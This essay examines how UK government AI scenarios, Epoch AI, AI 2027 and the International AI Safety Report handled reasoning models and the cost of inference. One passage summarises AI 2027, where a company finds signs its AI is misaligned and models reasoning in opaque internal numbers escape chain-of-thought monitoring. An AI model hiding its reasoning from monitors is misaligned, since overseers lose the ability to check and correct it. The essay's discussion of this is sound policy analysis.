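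Pure reasoning did come first, as Epoch AI predicted, but the gap on this benchmark was about a year. Epoch AI's prediction was about agents that could fully replace office workers, and a benchmark of short tasks can't show when those will arrive. Government Office for Science figures for 2026 suggest such agents were not yet common. Only about one in four British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

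Another of Epoch AI's forecasts has already come true. To find the next form of inference scaling, Epoch AI suggested asking how people put more thinking into a problem. Besides taking longer, they hire more people, so Epoch AI expected developers to train models to work in groups. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which it had trained to split work among up to 100 agents running in parallel. A scenario writer could use Epoch AI's method without inside knowledge.

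### What the British government changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science had two and a half years of evidence when it revised its scenarios, and it worked with AISI, which had studied inference budgets in detail. The new report lists reasoning among the changes since 2023. Its evidence annex, Annex B, says that larger pretraining runs drove progress until mid-2024, that post-training has recently brought the biggest gains, and that a "new reasoning paradigm" lets models give better answers with more inference compute. It also treats continued gains from inference as one way human-level AI could arrive before 2030.

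The shift had limited influence on the scenarios. The Government Office for Science reviewed its critical uncertainties and decided that the list still covered the main questions. In response to peer review, the office separated job losses from adoption, renamed some headings, and moved constraints such as compute from the heading on ownership and access to the one on capability.

Annex A describes three paths for capability without mentioning reasoning training or inference scaling. In the middle path, progress comes from "scaling existing architectures, algorithmic efficiencies, and scaffolding innovations" (scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). The fastest path adds AI systems that automate AI research. Reasoning could fit under any of these phrases, so the office has not excluded it, but a reader can't tell what would happen to any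 of the paths if inference scaling stopped working.

Annex C explains how each scenario differs from its predecessor. The reasons include a clearer account of misaligned AI, higher adoption where many people lose their jobs, and more attention to the benefits of open models. Neither reasoning nor the cost of inference is among them.

Running costs appear in the stories and vary between them. Scores again run from 1 to 5, and a high access score means that many developers compete and users can easily get the best systems.

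| Scenario | Capability | Access | What it costs to run AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Companies compete on price, and compute doesn't hold back adoption |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Scarce compute limits use of the best closed systems, so firms choose cheaper open ones |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Firms have to ration compute, which helps to keep people in their jobs |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | An AI worker costs far less than a human, though research that needs a lot of compute is expensive |
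| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | Cheap models allow widespread automation, and the leading American partnership directs millions of AI workers |

This is an improvement on 2023. An official can now test a plan against a future in which firms can't get enough compute to use AI as they want. The office also states that its scenarios with the most adoption and job losses assume AI will do a job at much lower cost than a person, and it calls this assumption highly uncertain. Two of the 2023 scenarios relied on a similar unstated assumption.

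But the costs have little to do with how a system gets its abilities. The most capable AI is in Take-Off, where it is also cheap and runs in millions of copies. No scenario has a system that surpasses human experts but is at first so expensive that its owner can run only a few thousand copies. Transformation Economy comes nearest, with its costly research. Annex B says access might become more expensive because models cost more to develop and organisations increasingly depend on them, but it does not mention the compute used for each answer.

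One figure in Annex B also greatly understates the effect of reasoning. The annex states that reasoning increased training efficiency by almost 90%, apparently citing Epoch AI's estimate that o1's gain on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to about nine times the pretraining compute. A ninefold gain means that a developer needs 89% less compute for the same score. A 90% increase in efficiency is less than a doubling, so a policymaker who took the figure literally would underestimate the gain almost fivefold.

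The revision also removed a useful scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which a leap came from low-compute open models. The Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off because both were about dangerous advanced systems. But in Take-Off, the American government controls access and notable developers have stopped publishing weights. Every scenario in the new set with a capability score above 1 scores 3 or less for access. The best open-weight models have stayed only months behind the leaders during very rapid progress, so high capability with open access seems at least as plausible as some of the combinations the office kept.

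### AI 2027 and the International AI Safety Report

AI 2027, published in April 2025, made reasoning central to its plot. In the scenario, the leading company makes two breakthroughs in March 2027. One lets its model think in internal numbers that carry much more information than a written chain of thought. The other is repeated amplification and distillation, which Ord had discussed two months before AI 2027 came out.

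AI 2027 puts much of the extra inference into training, where it speeds up progress, and still assumes that the resulting model is cheap to run. The company in the story runs 200,000 copies of its new AI programmer, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. Such numbers were calculated from estimates of chips and compute, so the writers had certainly thought about the cost of inference. But the story has only two endings, and inference is cheap in both. They differ in whether the company slows down after finding signs that its AI is misaligned.

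AI 2027 did use another consequence of reasoning models to distinguish its endings. Chain of thought had given developers a new way to monitor AI, and the scenario explores what happens if they lose it. In the safer ending, the company goes back to models that reason in readable English, so that people can check what the models are thinking.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adjusted more quickly. Work on the first edition finished in early December 2024, just before OpenAI announced o3, and Bengio added a note about o3's results before the report came out in January 2025. An update that October attributed recent progress mainly to reasoning training and inference rather than to larger models. By February 2026, the second edition treated inference scaling as an established way to improve AI. It said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly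 slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, and gave shortages of data and energy as examples of what might slow it.

| Publication | Reasoning | Cost of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Government scenarios, June 2026 | Background evidence; not a reason for any revision | Compute is scarce in some scenarios, but long answers are not the stated cause |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Drives the main advances; readable reasoning differs between the endings | Part of the calculations, and affordable in both endings |
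| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | A main explanation of recent progress | Not what separates its possible futures |

### Whether a scenario has to name the technique

The obvious defence of the 2023 scenarios is that their writers never set out to predict techniques. The Government Office for Science says the same of the new set, which focuses on outcomes in 2030 because details of particular models soon go out of date. If one of the five 2023 scenarios had prepared an official for what reasoning models did, it hardly matters that none of them included o1.

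In 2023 GO-Science also allowed for a shift like this. It noted that researchers were trying new architectures and training methods to improve planning and reasoning, but said it was uncertain which, if any, would succeed. It thought a new architecture might one day speed up progress as scaling had.

| What had happened by 2026 | Closest scenario from 2023 | How the scenario differed |
|---|---|---|
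| Capability jumped without a much larger pretraining run | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers made the leap in the late 2020s, by combining narrow systems |
| Other developers published comparable models within months | Unpredictable Advanced AI, or AI "Wild West" | The big labs had to catch up in the former; the latter had only moderately capable models |
| AI could work alone for hours | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A single company had a system it called AGI, near 2030 |
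| The best results cost far more than ordinary answers | None | The most advanced system was affordable to most people |

The defence works well for the spread of capabilities. GO-Science concluded from Unpredictable Advanced AI that if capable open models needed less compute, laws might have to cover anyone who developed or used them, not only large technology companies. It concluded from AI "Wild West", in which suppliers in authoritarian states sell good models at competitive prices, that policymakers should consider how rules would work if developers outside the United States caught up. An official who had acted on both conclusions would have been fairly well prepared for R1, although it came years earlier than the scenario's breakthrough and during rapid progress rather than a slowdown.

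However, that official would have had to combine pieces from different stories. GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of all five, which is sensible but makes the scenarios too easy to defend, because with five stories and five uncertainties, someone can find a precedent for almost anything afterwards. A fairer test is whether the scenarios would have led an official to ask the right question beforehand.

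On the cost of running models, nothing in the 2023 set would have prompted anyone to ask whether a model might be safe with a small budget and dangerous with a large one, or whether a company that had built a powerful system could afford to run many copies. GO-Science included constraints on compute among its smaller uncertainties, but discussed mostly chips for training. It could have added an uncertainty about how much compute a system would need for each task. That would not have required guessing what OpenAI was going to do, because the papers on Hex and chain of thought were already out and Davidson's model had a setting for it.
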